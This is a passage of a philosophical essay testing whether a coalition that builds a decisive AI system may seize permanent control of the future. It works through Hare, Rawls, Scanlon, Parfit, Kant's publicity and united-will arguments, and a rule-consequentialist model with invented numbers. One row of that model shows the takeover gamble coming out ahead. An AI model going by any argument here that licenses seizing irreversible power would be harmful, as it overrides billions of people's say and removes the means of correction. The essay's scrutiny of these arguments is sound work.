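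The confidence maxim is harder for a member of A to accept. He would have to agree that B, if confident and able, should overrule A and permanently end the happy future. Hare's Nazi would go to the camp for his ideal, but A's member would have to give up his. The more devoted he is to happiness, the more reason he has to refuse, unless he is gambling for high stakes. The only fanatics who could will the confidence maxim for its own sake are those whose ideal is conviction itself, and who think that anyone sure enough and strong enough deserves to rule, whatever they are sure of. A, B and C do not think that. Their members can escape Hare's argument only by adopting a rule that already settles the matter in their own side's favor, which is how Bayle's sects read the command to establish the truth.

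### Ideals as preferences

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tightened his argument to answer the fanatic. When I ask what I ought to do, I have to find a principle I can prescribe for every situation, including those in which I occupy other people's roles. Hare holds that to think of a role as possibly mine is already to give weight to its occupant's preferences as if they were my own. I can therefore accept only a principle that gives equal weight to equally strong preferences, whoever has them. Hare treats an ideal as just a preference about how things should be for everyone, so if I let mine override the stronger or more widespread wishes of other people, I am a kind of egoist. The result is a form of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy preferences instead of maximizing happiness.

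This takes away the special standing that A's doctrine had for its members. The greatest possible happiness becomes one thing that some people want, just as others want to keep their forests or their holy days. Billions of people would prefer not to be replaced by digital minds, and A's members would need absurdly strong preferences to outweigh them. But this result depends on the numbers. If B's faith spread to most of humankind, and the faithful wanted above all to see everyone under the law, the sum might favour B. A's members might also claim that the trillions of digital minds they plan to create would have preferences too.

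Many philosophers doubted that merely prescribing universally could commit anyone to so definite a morality. Some of their doubts concern imagining being someone else. Hare's argument requires that I might have been Napoleon, and that to suppose this is already to want, for that case, what Napoleon wanted. Coetzee (1992), in *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism*, argues that this adds a new premise, that knowing other people's preferences gives me the same preferences, whereas Hare's earlier case rested only on the logic of moral words. Coetzee objects that the wants I take on in this way are not properly mine, so I can know about them without acting on them. For example, a member of A may understand exactly what a member of C feels about a forest and still want the land for computers.

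It is also unclear which preferences count. People have wishes about things that may never affect them, such as their neighbours' diets or sexual habits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways for Hare to include or exclude these wishes, and remarks that having such options is embarrassing for someone who hoped to derive a precise theory from the logic of moral concepts. The choice matters a great deal for the coalitions, because their visions are mostly wishes about how other people live. If those wishes count, B's desire that strangers keep the religious law is a reason, however small, to compel them to keep it. If only people's wishes about their own experiences count, the three visions largely drop out of the calculation, along with most of the case for a takeover.

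*Interests and Moral Ideals* (Berki, 1974) had already attacked the distinction on which the original argument rested. Hare called a person a liberal if he subordinates his ideals to a principle that takes people's interests into account, and a fanatic if he lets his ideals override those interests. Berki thought that interests and ideals cannot be separated, and that we can tell liberals from fanatics only by looking at the substance of what they want. The coalitions support his view. A's ideal is the greatest possible amount of happiness, which is made of interests, so A's members will call themselves liberals. B's members believe that living under the law is the best thing that can happen to a person, so they would not admit to overriding anybody's interests either.

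### Imagining other positions

Hare's proposal is one of several attempts to make universalizing impartial. Thomas Nagel and John Rawls each proposed another as a reading of Kant's formula, but Parfit thinks their proposals are better understood as revisions of it. Nagel suggested that when we ask whether we could will everyone to act as we do, we should imagine that we are going to be in everyone else's position. Parfit doubts that Kant meant this, because Kant tells the man who refuses to help others to consider only the help he would want for himself. But Nagel's revision does work in the case of the hotel owner, who would not will the exclusion if he expected to be turned away himself.

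Whether Nagel's instruction works on A depends on whether A's members keep their own convictions when they imagine being members of C. If one of them does, he will still welcome the takeover, as the fanatic would. He will want to stop it if he takes on C's convictions along with C's circumstances. The instruction, as Parfit reports it, does not settle which he should do.

Rawls raised a different problem about Hare's version of this thought experiment, and it applies to Nagel's too. Someone who imagines living everyone's life will tend to treat all the lives as one, so that gains in some make up for losses in others. But the people who lose are not the people who gain, so nobody is compensated. Under A's plan, someone who expected to live trillions of happy digital lives as well as a few billion human ones might think it reasonable to give up the human ones, but people who have only a human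 life to live would not.

Rawls's own proposal is a veil of ignorance. We imagine choosing principles without knowing anything about ourselves or our circumstances, including whose position we will be in. He also assumes that each person will choose mainly to promote their own well-being. Nobody behind the veil can argue from the doctrine of happiness or from revealed law, because nobody knows which of them, if either, they believe. They know that far more people would live under the winning coalition than would belong to it, but not which coalition would win.

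Rawls argues that people who have no idea of the probabilities should make the worst position they might end up in as good as possible. The worst position under the confidence maxim is very bad, since the people in it can't improve it against the winner's wishes, so people behind the veil would have strong reason to reject the maxim. But Parfit describes a case in which Rawls's reasoning gives a badly wrong answer. Either Green lives to twenty-five and a thousand other people live to eighty, or Green lives to twenty-six and the others live to thirty. By Rawls's reasoning, we should give Green her extra year, even though each of the others would lose fifty years. Rawls himself accepts that his reasoning has extreme implications outside the basic structure of society.

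Parfit thinks it would be just as impartial to suppose that we have an equal chance of being anyone. Rawls concedes that people who supposed this would choose the principle that maximized average well-being. The verdict on the coalitions would then depend on forecasts. The confidence maxim still looks like a poor bet, because only A aims at well-being as such, A may not win, and the contest may turn into a war. But it would be a better bet if A had a long lead and people behind the veil knew it.

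The veil's exclusion of people's convictions is harder to defend. Parfit says that the veil achieves impartiality "crudely, like frontal lobotomy", because it suppresses disagreements instead of resolving them. B's members will ask why they should choose rules as though they did not know what God has commanded. Those who already want fair terms with A and C can answer that A and C are setting aside their convictions too. But a member who thinks God's command matters more than fair terms has no reason to accept the veil.

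### What everyone could will

If people instead know exactly who they are and must agree on the rules, the strongest actor regains its advantage. A is four months ahead and has less to lose if the talks fail, so it can hold out for rules that favour it. Parfit notes that some philosophers accept such results. On David Gauthier's view, morality presupposes mutual benefit, and it would not be wrong to injure or kill people if we would have been no worse off had they never existed. A would be better off if B and C had never existed, so on this view it would not be wrong for A to injure or kill them.

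T. M. Scanlon, an American philosopher, suggested asking which principles everyone could will. In Parfit's version, each person imagines having the power to choose, alone, which principles everyone will accept. We ought to act on the principles that every person could rationally choose in that position. Nobody bargains, because nobody needs anyone else's agreement, and the people who would bear a rule's burdens can in effect veto it. The hotel owner can no longer pass the test by being content with his own rule, since the people he turns away could not rationally choose it. The fanatic's willingness to suffer for his ideal no longer helps him either, because it gives no one else a reason to choose the same principle. On this version the confidence maxim seems to fail even when A has a clear lead, because C's members know they are behind and have strong reasons not to choose a rule under which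 a rival may permanently overrule them.

Parfit shows how the method can yield a definite principle when people are dividing something that nobody owns or has a special claim to, and the total benefit is the same however they divide it. Everyone could rationally choose equal shares. Any other principle gives somebody less than an equal share, and that person could not rationally choose it. One could treat a say in the world's future this way, and the rule would then be an equal say for everyone. A's members would deny that the conditions hold, because they think that the total benefit depends very much on who decides and that being right gives them a special claim. B's members would say the same about themselves.

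How much such claims count depends on what Parfit allows people to know and believe when they choose. They must set aside their beliefs about which acts are wrong, so C's members cannot reject the confidence maxim on the ground that takeovers are wrong, and B's members cannot defend it on the ground that God permits them. But they may keep their beliefs about which outcomes are good. Parfit thinks we all have reasons to want some outcomes, such as those in which fewer people suffer or die young. He also supposes that the people choosing know all the relevant facts and have no false beliefs about their reasons. A's belief in the value of happiness therefore counts if it is true, and B's belief in the law does not count if it is false.

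A could appeal to a revision Parfit also discusses, which applies to single acts. On this revision, an act is wrong unless everyone could rationally choose that the agent do it. Parfit thinks a woman in danger could rationally consent to rescuers leaving her to die if they could use the time to save five other people. By the same reasoning, if A's values are correct and its future would be the best, C's members might be able to consent to A's takeover once they knew this. The revision would then permit whichever coalition had the correct values to take control, as the truth maxim does.

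Choosing principles for everyone to accept makes this harder. The people who choose are free of error, but the people who will live by the principles are not. Parfit uses this point against the view that everyone should simply do whatever would make things go best. If everyone believed that, he says, things would be unlikely to go best, and so some people could not rationally choose that everyone believe it. The same holds for the truth maxim. A well-informed person who knew that A was right would also know that B and C, on accepting the principle, would apply it to themselves. She might still choose it if she knew that A was certain to win. But no member of A has that kind of knowledge, and B's members believe that they are the ones who are right. (Parfit goes on to argue that the principles everyone could rationally choose are those of rule-consequentialism.)

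Scanlon and Parfit, in *Responses*, disagree about what else may count as a reason to reject a principle, and their disagreement affects A's digital minds. Scanlon holds that people may reject a principle because of the burdens it puts on individuals, but may not add those burdens together. Suppose doctors can give one person twenty more years of life or give a thousand people five more years each. Parfit objects that the thousand have the stronger claim, since together they stand to lose 5,000 years. He would also let people reject a principle because it would make things go much worse, even if it would be worse for nobody. His example is an energy policy that lowers the quality of life in later centuries but also changes who is born, so the people who live then would not otherwise have existed.

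On Scanlon's view, nobody can complain on behalf of minds that A never creates, because those minds bear no burden. But the people A would overrule or replace have about as strong a complaint as anyone could have. With Parfit's changes, A can argue that a world without those minds would be much worse, and that this gives even C's members some reason to accept a rule that would create them. This argument works only if A's theory of value is correct, and C could reply that a world without human beings would be worse still. Scanlon's version is therefore safer for anyone who wants to rule out the takeover regardless of which coalition is right.

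Parfit thinks many acts are wrong because people do not in fact consent to them, even if they could rationally have done so. He said this in reply to the philosopher Susan Wolf, who objected that he had abandoned the Kantian idea of respect for autonomy. He suggested that everyone has rights not to be treated in certain ways without their actual consent. If these include a right to some say in how the world is governed, A would violate that right by seizing power without people's consent, even if its values were correct.

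## Kant's tests for political power: publicity, consent and rebellion

When Kant wrote about governments in the 1790s, he applied the universal law test but also asked whether a plan would still work once its author had announced it, and who has the authority to force a rule on other people. These questions suit Coalition A better than the example of the lying borrower does, because A proposes to govern.

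### The publicity test

Kant set out the publicity test in the second appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). In David Colclasure's translation, an action that affects other people's rights is unjust if its maxim is "incompatible with publicity". Kant means that I act unjustly if stating my maxim openly would defeat my aim by making everyone resist me. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on publicity calls the test hypothetical, because you only have to imagine announcing the maxim and ask whether the plan would still work.

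Much secrecy is innocent, so a need for it may not show injustice. The police do not say which house they will search tomorrow. But the test applies to maxims, and the police could announce that they search without warning when a judge has agreed, and still find evidence. Kant adds that the resistance must be universal, and predictable without knowing anything about the particular people involved. He thinks only the injustice of the plan could explain such resistance. This helps with the German civilian who lies to the police to protect Jews. She could not tell the police her maxim, but they would resist because of their own purpose, and she threatens nobody. But Kant does not discuss such a case, and some of his examples seem to require resistance from only one powerful party.

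Three of Kant's examples concern relations between states. If a state announced that it would break its promises whenever its own welfare was at stake, other states would avoid it or unite against it. If a weak state announced that it would attack any neighbour that grew too strong, it would provoke that neighbour to strike first. If a large state announced that it would annex a small one that divided its territory, small states would form alliances, or other powers that wanted the small state for themselves would intervene.

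His best-known example is rebellion. Kant grants that a tyrant who loses his throne suffers no wrong, but he thinks the subjects do wrong by overthrowing him. He imagines the people, before they found their state, considering whether to announce that they will use force against its head on certain occasions. If they did, they would be claiming lawful power over him, and he would not be the head. They could not then found the state they wanted, so they would have to hide their intention. Kant concludes that rebellion is unjust.

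Suppose that Coalition A's system is a year from completion, and A still needs electricity, computer chips, employees and a government that leaves it alone. A announces the confidence maxim, including the part about overruling those who object. The members of B and C would try to stop it, and so would most people who had never thought about what the best future would be, because all of them would lose their say in how they live. A's plan would almost certainly fail, so it fails Kant's publicity test too. Under the universal law test, A could reply that B and C will never have the means to do the same. That reply doesn't help A here, because the publicity test depends only on what its rivals would do if they knew A was acting on the maxim.

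A's members may say that people would resist because they do not understand how good the future would be. But A could include its arguments in the announcement. If the arguments persuaded people, the plan would pass the publicity test and A would not need to overrule anyone. A has already made its case to B and C, however, and they were not convinced.

### Power that needs no secrecy

Failing the publicity test shows that a maxim is unjust, but Kant saw that passing it does not show that a maxim is just, since "whoever has decisive authority need not make a secret of his maxims". In his discussion of rebellion, the ruler can say openly that he will execute the leaders of any revolt, even if he was the first to break the fundamental law, because he has enough power to carry out the threat. The people fail the test and the ruler passes it largely because the ruler is stronger.

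Once A's system works, A could therefore publish its maxim and lose nothing, as could B if B had finished first. When a group already has decisive control, passing the publicity test is no evidence that its maxim is just.

The timing of the test therefore matters. Kant's people consider their maxim before they found the state, and his large state would have to declare its intentions in advance. If we follow these examples, we should test A's policy at the time A adopts it. A's members chose to seize power and worked towards it for years while exposure would have stopped them. Waiting until nobody can resist does not make their policy just. This extends what Kant says, and it still does not cover one kind of group. A laboratory that never planned to take power might discover that its system is far stronger than anyone expected, and could then form its maxim and announce it on the same day.

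*Toward Perpetual Peace* ends with the affirmative principle that "all maxims that require publicity (in order that they not miss their aim)" agree with both right and politics. Kant reasons that a maxim that can succeed only when the public knows about it must fit the public's general aim of happiness and remove people's mistrust. For example, an agreement between A, B and C to inspect one another's work is useless unless all three know its terms. The takeover does not require publicity, because A does not need anyone outside to know or trust its plan.

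Kant postponed explaining this principle, and it needs more explanation than he gave. A dictator who controls a city by threatening to punish whole families also needs everyone to know about the threat, so his policy would pass. The principle is more plausible if we limit it to maxims that need people's willing cooperation. A group with decisive control could then satisfy it by choosing policies that would fail if people did not trust the group, such as handing over the means of shutting its system down, although the principle does not require this.

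There may also be a duty to be open regardless of the test's result. *Making the Ideal Real* (2016) reads Kant as holding that we have a moral duty not to keep our maxims secret. Korsgaard thinks we may sometimes sidestep the moral law when we face evil, but the article argues that publicity is the better way to deal with it. Such a duty would require A to be open now, while other people could still act on what they learned.

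### Why one group's will cannot bind everyone

Kant has another argument, which does not depend on secrecy. In the *Doctrine of Right*, the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he holds that one person's will is not a law for anybody else. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein explains this through property in *Three Defects in the State of Nature* (2009). Suppose I take land that nobody owns, so that you must now keep off it even when I am away. I have put you under a new obligation without asking you. It is hard to see how I could have the power to do that alone, and on Kant's view I do not. My act binds you only if I am using a power that everyone has conferred through public institutions. Kant contrasts my "unilateral" will with the "omnilateral" will of all of us together.

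Ripstein distinguishes putting people under new obligations from merely changing their circumstances. Leading a group of children along a quiet trail may annoy people who go there for solitude, and buying a rare stamp disappoints others who were saving up for it. Neither act creates a new duty. The other collectors, for example, already had to leave alone a stamp that was not theirs. The distinction also helps with the gold medal and the last ticket, which caused trouble for the universal law test. The winner and the ticket buyer leave everyone else with the same duties as before, whereas A would tell billions of people how to live and force them to comply.

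John Locke thought that people need government because they are biased in their own favour and know too little. Kant argues that they would need it even without these failings, "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be". Without public institutions, nobody has the authority to make rules for others, enforce them, or settle disputes about them. In a republic, the legislature, the executive and the courts each hold one of these three kinds of authority.

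Even if A's values are correct, A is still a private group and lacks the authority to impose them. As Ripstein puts Kant's view, other people may not force you to take part in arrangements merely because you would benefit. Bayle's argument depended on the mistakes that rival sects would make in applying a rule, but this one would hold even if nobody made mistakes.

### What a whole people could agree to

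In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant writes that "an individual will cannot legislate for a commonwealth" (trans. H. B. Nisbet). His test for lawmakers is that a law is just if a whole people could possibly have agreed to it, even if they would now refuse. The united will therefore does not have to come from a vote or a historical contract. A law creating a hereditary ruling class would fail this test, but a war tax that falls on everyone in proportion would pass, even if the taxpayers think the war unnecessary.

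This looks lenient enough to help A, whose members might say that a whole people could agree to be as happy as possible. But Kant also says that no people could impose on itself a law fixing a church's doctrines for ever, because it would stop their descendants from understanding more and correcting past mistakes. This plainly rules out Coalition B's plan, and it counts against A and C, because each of them would settle a question about how to live so that no later generation could reopen it. Kant also says that nobody can give up all his rights by contract, since he would be giving up the right to make contracts, on which the agreement depends. On that view, even a unanimous vote could not give A power that no one could ever take back.

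Kant did not include everyone in the united will. He gave the vote only to adult men who supported themselves without being servants or hired labourers. Anyone who uses his argument against A has to extend it to all the people A would rule.

A's one good reply is that every government began with somebody using force. Kant accepts this. He says that no single person can create a common will, so only force can establish a lawful condition. He also says that I may require a neighbour with whom I share no law to either join me in a common legal order or move away. A might claim that it is merely founding a state for the whole world.

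But the neighbour in Kant's example joins a legal order that covers both of us. According to Varden's *Kant's Four Political Conditions*, force between private people before there is a state is unilateral and at most provisionally rightful. It becomes fully rightful when a public authority sets the limits on behalf of everyone. A does not propose to set up such an authority, since A would keep the power to make final decisions for itself.

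Kant also opposed a single world ruler. He preferred separate states, even with the constant danger of war, to one power that absorbed the rest, which he thought would become "a soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. An AI system that could enforce rules anywhere might remove that weakness and allow the despotism to last.

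### Ruling people for their own good

In *Theory and Practice*, Kant calls a government founded on benevolence, like that of a father towards his children, "the greatest conceivable despotism". Its subjects have to wait for the ruler to decide how they ought to be happy. A's members do not think of themselves as despots, because they want people to be happy, but Kant thought that this motive made matters worse. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004) notes, he rejects this kind of government even when the ruler is kind. People disagree about what happiness consists in, so Kant thinks each person may seek it in his own way, as long as he leaves others the same freedom.

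The Kant Lexicon's *Despotism* distinguishes this paternal sense of the word from another, in which the same person makes and carries out the laws. A would be despotic in both senses.

Robert Taylor argues that Kant consistently supported enlightened absolutism, the rule of a reforming monarch, as a stage on the way to self-government. A might offer to rule as such a monarch. But on Taylor's account the monarch himself begins the transition to democracy, while A wants a result that no later vote can change. If A sincerely meant to hand over power, it would be acting on a different maxim.

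Kant also doubts that rulers remain good judges. Plato wanted philosophers to be kings, and Kant replies in *Toward Perpetual Peace* that this is not even desirable, because "holding power unavoidably corrupts the free judgment of reason". Instead, he advises kings to let philosophers speak in public. In *Theory and Practice* he calls freedom of the pen the only safeguard of the people's rights, and adds that a ruler who suppresses it loses the information he needs to correct his mistakes.

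Kant states the claim about corruption as a fact without arguing for it, and "unavoidably" is surely too strong. Still, the claim is awkward for A, whose members think they should rule because they judge well. They formed that view while they were one group among several. If Kant is even partly right, the people who run the world after the takeover will reason less well than the people who decided on it.

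### Does Kant protect tyrants?

Many readers distrust Kant's political principles because of what he says about revolution. In *Theory and Practice* he calls rebellion the greatest crime in a commonwealth and says the ban on it is absolute, even if the ruler has broken the original contract. He argues that nobody has the authority to settle a dispute between the people and their ruler. The people call the ruler a tyrant, the ruler calls them disobedient, and neither side may judge its own case. If they appointed a judge above them both, that judge would be the real head of state.

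Kant's ban on rebellion shocked his contemporaries too. Maliks (2023) quotes Ludwig Heinrich Jakob, who popularized Kant's philosophy and in 1796 could not believe that Kant meant it, because he thought unconditional obedience contradicted Kant's whole moral system. Parfit's case of the citizen who kills a tyrant makes the ban look just as bad.

In the running case, though, A would be the rebel, because its members live under governments that it would overrule. Overruling foreign governments would also be conquest. Kant's ban on rebellion condemns the takeover however badly the governments behave and however good A's intentions are.

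Kant's view of successful revolts creates a difficulty, because a plotter such as A could conclude from it that he only has to win. Kant says that when a revolt succeeds, the old ruler becomes a subject and may not try to regain power. He also says that if a revolution produces a more lawful constitution, nobody may bring back the old one, although the state could rightly have punished the revolutionaries while they were still fighting.

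Kant would answer that success does not make the seizure right. He says that if the revolutions in Switzerland, the Netherlands and Britain had failed, readers of history would think their celebrated leaders had deserved execution. The result affects our judgement, in his view, but the principles of right stay the same. He also mocks politicians who follow the rule "act and make excuses", seizing power when they can and justifying it later, when their success will be the best argument for it. But this answer would not trouble a plotter who wanted obedience and did not care about being in the right.

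Present-day Kantians limit the duty to obey, starting from a passage in Kant's *Anthropology*. Varden explains that the passage classifies political conditions by whether they contain law, freedom and *Gewalt* (usually translated as "force", though Varden uses "violence"). Barbarism has only force, despotism has law and force without freedom, anarchy has law and freedom without force, and a republic has all three.

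Ripstein uses the distinction in the last chapter of *Force and Freedom*, which Bertram (2010) summarizes in *Ripstein, Kant and barbarism*. A despotic state may be unjust but guarantees everyone's property and safety most of the time, so its subjects must obey it and petition for change. Under barbarism, gangsters use the machinery of the state to do as they like, so there is no sovereign to rebel against, and people may use force to bring one another under a proper constitution. On this view, Germans could rightly rise against the Nazis. Grgic likewise accepts that there is no right of rebellion, strictly speaking, but holds that people may resist barbaric regimes because such regimes have no real claim to be states.

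Bertram doubts that the line is clear enough. He asks whether someone living in Madrid around 1950 had to obey Franco's government. The United States before the Civil War may have been barbaric towards enslaved people and constitutional towards others, and he wonders whether a white New Yorker could have joined a slave revolt. Jon Mandle replies in the comments that a slave-holding society is certainly barbaric, and that the theory is meant to show which considerations matter, not to supply a formula.

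Coalition A makes the problem harder. If it replaced people with digital minds against their will, its rule would be barbaric on any reading. But a more careful coalition could keep the courts open and the streets safe, and decide everything else itself. That looks like despotism, which Ripstein says people must obey. Pointing to how A came to power would not help, because Ripstein holds that a rightful condition cannot depend on "the justice of its founders" (quoted by Enzo Rossi, another participant in the discussion). Ripstein has good reason to hold this, since hardly any state would meet that requirement.

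Hoffman's *Obedience, Justice & Progress* gives a more useful account of when people may resist. She argues that Kant's ban on rebellion conflicts with his own belief that we have a duty to work for political progress, and that people may resist where the constitution restricts or destroys the means of future change. Decisive control destroys those means, even if life under it is orderly. But resistance to a completed takeover would fail, so Hoffman's permission is useful in practice only while the seizure is under way.

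### Are these principles stronger than the universal law test?

Kant would not have wanted to choose between the universal law test and the formal principle of right. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* he states them in almost the same words, and says that the principle of right comes before any end we might want to pursue. Scholars disagree about how closely right and morality are connected. *The Moral Foundation of Right* treats right as the part of morality that we may enforce by coercion. *Why the Doctrine of Right does not belong in the Metaphysics of Morals* argues that right lies outside morality as the categorical imperative defines it. If that is correct, someone could seize power on a maxim that passes the universal law test and still have no right to rule.

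The publicity test is easier to use than the universal law test and harder to evade with a tailored maxim, because other people will respond to what A plans to do to them, however A describes it. But it has the same weakness when A is far enough ahead, since both tests depend on whether the plan would still succeed under certain conditions, and A's plan would.

The argument from the united will is the stronger one. It does not depend on the size of A's lead or on whether A's values are correct, and it explains how the people under A could object that A had no authority to decide for them. One can accept this argument and still reject, as Hoffman does, Kant's claim that people have a duty to obey whoever wins.

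The argument needs a premise that A's members may reject, that nobody may be subject to another person's choices without public authority. The universal law test was supposed to work without such a premise, by showing a person that his maxim conflicted with his own will. A member of A can consistently say that the happiness of trillions matters more than who makes the decision. The argument gives him no reason to change his mind, but it gives everyone else a reason to outlaw the takeover without having to judge which future is best. B and C can use it against A only if they accept that it also rules out their own plans.

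## Would people do better if the rule were generally accepted?

Members of Coalition A may care more about how the future turns out than about who has the authority to decide. Rule-consequentialists can address this concern, because they ask whether the world would go better if people generally accepted the rule that A proposes to act on. George Berkeley, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as arguably the first rule-consequentialist, wrote in 1712 that we should frame rules for the good of mankind but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule". He was defending a doctrine Kant also held, that subjects must not resist the supreme power.

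### Hooker's test, step by step

Driver (2002), in *Ideal Code, Real World*, a review of Brad Hooker's book of the same title, calls his theory the best version of rule-consequentialism going. Hooker's test looks for the code of rules that it would be best for nearly everyone in each new generation to take to heart. He compares whole codes, but we can test one disputed rule by keeping the rest of the code the same:

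1. Write down the rival rules. Here they are the confidence maxim and a sharing rule, "No group takes decisive control, however sure it is of its values, and any group that could do so submits to shared institutions".
2. Imagine teaching each rule to a generation of children who have not yet learned any moral code, and suppose that about nine in ten come to accept it.
3. List the possible results of each rule. Multiply the value of each result by its probability and add up the products.
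4. Subtract the costs of teaching the rule, and the costs that arise because people know that others accept it.
5. Choose the rule with the higher total. If the totals are equal, choose the one closer to conventional morality.

The test uses imagined children because adults already have moral beliefs. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker discusses people who grew up thinking that members of one religion are superior to everyone else. It would be very hard to make them tolerant, but he refuses to count that difficulty, because then the fact that people already hold a prejudice would be a reason to keep it. So B's members cannot use their own difficulty in accepting the sharing rule as an argument against it.

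Hooker supposes that only 90 percent of people accept the code, because no teaching works on everyone. He admits that any exact figure is somewhat arbitrary. If everyone accepted good rules and kept them, the code would not need rules about punishment, and he wants a code for a world that does need them. The 10 percent who don't accept the code matter more here than they do for lying or theft, since one group with decisive control could make everyone else's restraint pointless. The sharing rule therefore needs companion rules for dealing with those who break it.

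The arithmetic in the third step is simple, but choosing the probabilities is harder. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives the example of an act with a 40 per cent chance of a result worth 5 and a 60 per cent chance of a result worth −3, which has an expected value of 2 − 1.8, or 0.2. In the Stanford Encyclopedia, Hooker says the probabilities should be rational estimates based on the evidence available at the time, not whatever estimates people happen to hold. A's certainty that its values are correct is therefore not a reason to set that probability at 100 per cent.

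The confidence maxim is easier to teach than the sharing rule. Hooker illustrates why this matters with a simple code that is worth *n* once people accept it and a more demanding one that is worth *n* + 5. If the burden of teaching is 1 for the simple code and 7 for the demanding one, the simple code is better overall, by *n* − 1 to *n* − 2. "Take control if you are sure and able" is easy to learn and requires no sacrifice. The sharing rule requires people to hold back just when they are most certain that doing so is a mistake.

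Mistrust is a reason to think people would do worse if the rule were generally accepted. Hooker thinks that if people judged every act by its results, and knew how much bias distorts such judgements, they would be wise to spend much of their attention and resources on protecting themselves, and they would hardly cooperate. Peter Singer and David Lewis, however, both argued in 1972 that trust would survive in a society of people who judged each act by its results. They may be right about people who agree on what is good, but A, B and C do not agree. If all three accept the confidence maxim, B has reason to hide its progress, refuse inspections and keep its safety discoveries to itself, even if A never makes a move.

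The tie-break in the fifth step also favours sharing. Hooker prefers the more conventional of two equally good codes because social changes often have unexpected bad effects, and bigger changes leave more room for them. An irreversible takeover would be among the biggest changes.

### Parfit's argument that Kant leads to the same rules

Parfit thought that a Kantian should end up with these rules too. His revised version of Kant's formula tells everyone to follow the rules that everyone could rationally will that everyone accept. As Hooker (2021), in *Parfit’s Final Arguments in Normative Ethics*, explains it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

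1. What people can rationally will depends on their reasons. They have reasons to want what is good for themselves, what is good for those close to them, and what is good for everyone impartially. As before, they may not appeal to the wrongness of an act.
2. Someone who chooses rules for everyone to accept, everywhere and for all time, affects an immense number of people. The impartial reasons for choosing the rules that would make things go best are therefore strong enough for anyone to choose them rationally, even at a cost to herself and her family.
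3. There are no other rules that everyone has sufficient reason to choose.
4. So the rules that everyone could rationally will are the ones that would make things go best, which are the rules of rule-consequentialism.

Parfit added Scanlon's theory to form his Triple Theory, but the three theories agree only if Scanlon gives up his ban on adding up different people's burdens.

Hooker is not surprised that the theories agree, because philosophers revise a moral theory until it fits their firmest convictions about right and wrong. The best versions of several theories are therefore bound to fit the same convictions. He would add common-sense morality, and perhaps virtue ethics, to the theories that agree. This makes the agreement weaker evidence than it would be if three independent lines of reasoning had reached the same conclusion.

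The argument also weakens an objection available to the weaker coalitions. When each person could refuse a principle because of its burdens on her, C's members could reject the confidence maxim on the ground that a rival might permanently overrule them. But if the maxim would in fact make things go best, the second step implies that they have sufficient reason to accept it. Anyone who follows Parfit this far therefore has to work out whether the maxim would make things go best.

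### A model with invented numbers

A small model shows what the answer depends on. Let the best achievable future be worth 1. *No Easy Eutopia*, a companion essay to *Convergence and Compromise*, measures other futures by means of gambles with near-term extinction, which we can set at 0. A future is then worth 0.3 if having it for certain would be exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. Four other quantities are needed:

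- *w* is the value of a future under rulers with mistaken values.
- *s* is the value of a future in which different groups share power.
- *c* is the cost of the struggle for control, including the mistrust that comes with it.
- *p* is the share of groups acting on the rule whose values are right.

These scores rate futures by the correct values, whoever holds them. They differ from the scores in the earlier calculation about high stakes, where A's members valued futures by their own doctrine and *w* was the chance of a ruinous war.

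Assume that a group with the right values is as likely to win as any other group, and that it brings about the best future if it wins. If people generally accept the confidence maxim, the expected value is *p* + (1 − *p*)*w* − *c*. The maxim beats sharing if this is more than *s*, which means that

*p* > (*s* + *c* − *w*) / (1 − *w*).

The three coalitions want incompatible things, so at most one of them is right and *p* is at most 1/3. The table applies the formula to three cases, using invented numbers throughout.

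| Case | *w* | *s* | *c* | *p* must exceed | Value of the maxim if *p* = 1/3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing goes fairly well | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.23 | Fails |
| Sharing goes badly | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.28 | Passes |
| Sharing goes badly, and mistaken rulers are worse than extinction | −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.4 | −0.05 | Fails |

The middle row shows that rule-consequentialism does not always forbid taking power. If a shared future would waste nearly all possible value, and a mistaken ruler could do little worse, it is better to gamble on three confident groups than to share. In the last row, the only change is that mistaken rulers do active harm, for instance by creating vast numbers of minds that suffer, and sharing becomes the better choice.

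A's members will want to use their own confidence as *p*. If they are 90 per cent sure of their values, then in the first case they will value the maxim at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, far above the 0.3 for sharing. But B and C are also 90 per cent sure and will get the same figure. At most one of the three is right, so groups that are 90 per cent sure are right at most a third of the time. Because the test is about what happens when everyone accepts the rule, *p* has to be the success rate of everyone who would follow it. A's members can stay just as sure that they are the exception, as long as they see that the rule also gives control to everyone else who thinks so.

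One third is also the highest *p* can be, and it is that high only if one of the coalitions is certain to be right. If there is only a 30 per cent chance that any of them is right, *p* is 0.1 and the middle case is a tie. A belief that makes *s* low also tends to make *p* low. Someone may expect little from a shared future because only a narrow range of futures is good, but then a coalition chosen for its confidence is also likely to miss that range.

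How heavily Hooker's priority for the worst off counts against A depends on the numbers. Suppose each of the eight billion people A overrules counts five times as much as a digital mind. Together they would count as much as 40 billion digital minds, far fewer than the trillions A plans to create.

### How good would a shared future be?

Much of the disagreement about takeovers is about *s*. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept that good futures are a narrow target. They do not claim that we are likely to hit it, but they deny that a narrow target implies that our chances are tiny and the expected value of the future is barely above zero. They point out that very few ways of shaping metal make a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them.

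Their main hope is trade between groups with different values. Suppose most people want a pleasant future of a familiar kind, and a small minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they want. Sometimes one use of resources can satisfy two groups. If one cares only about bliss and the other about wisdom, they could create beings who have both.

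In the example, A, B and C cannot all get what they want, but less extreme versions of them might. C could keep the earth as it is while A filled distant galaxies with happy minds, if A gave up replacing anyone on earth. Trade works least well between groups that want the same resources for different purposes. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

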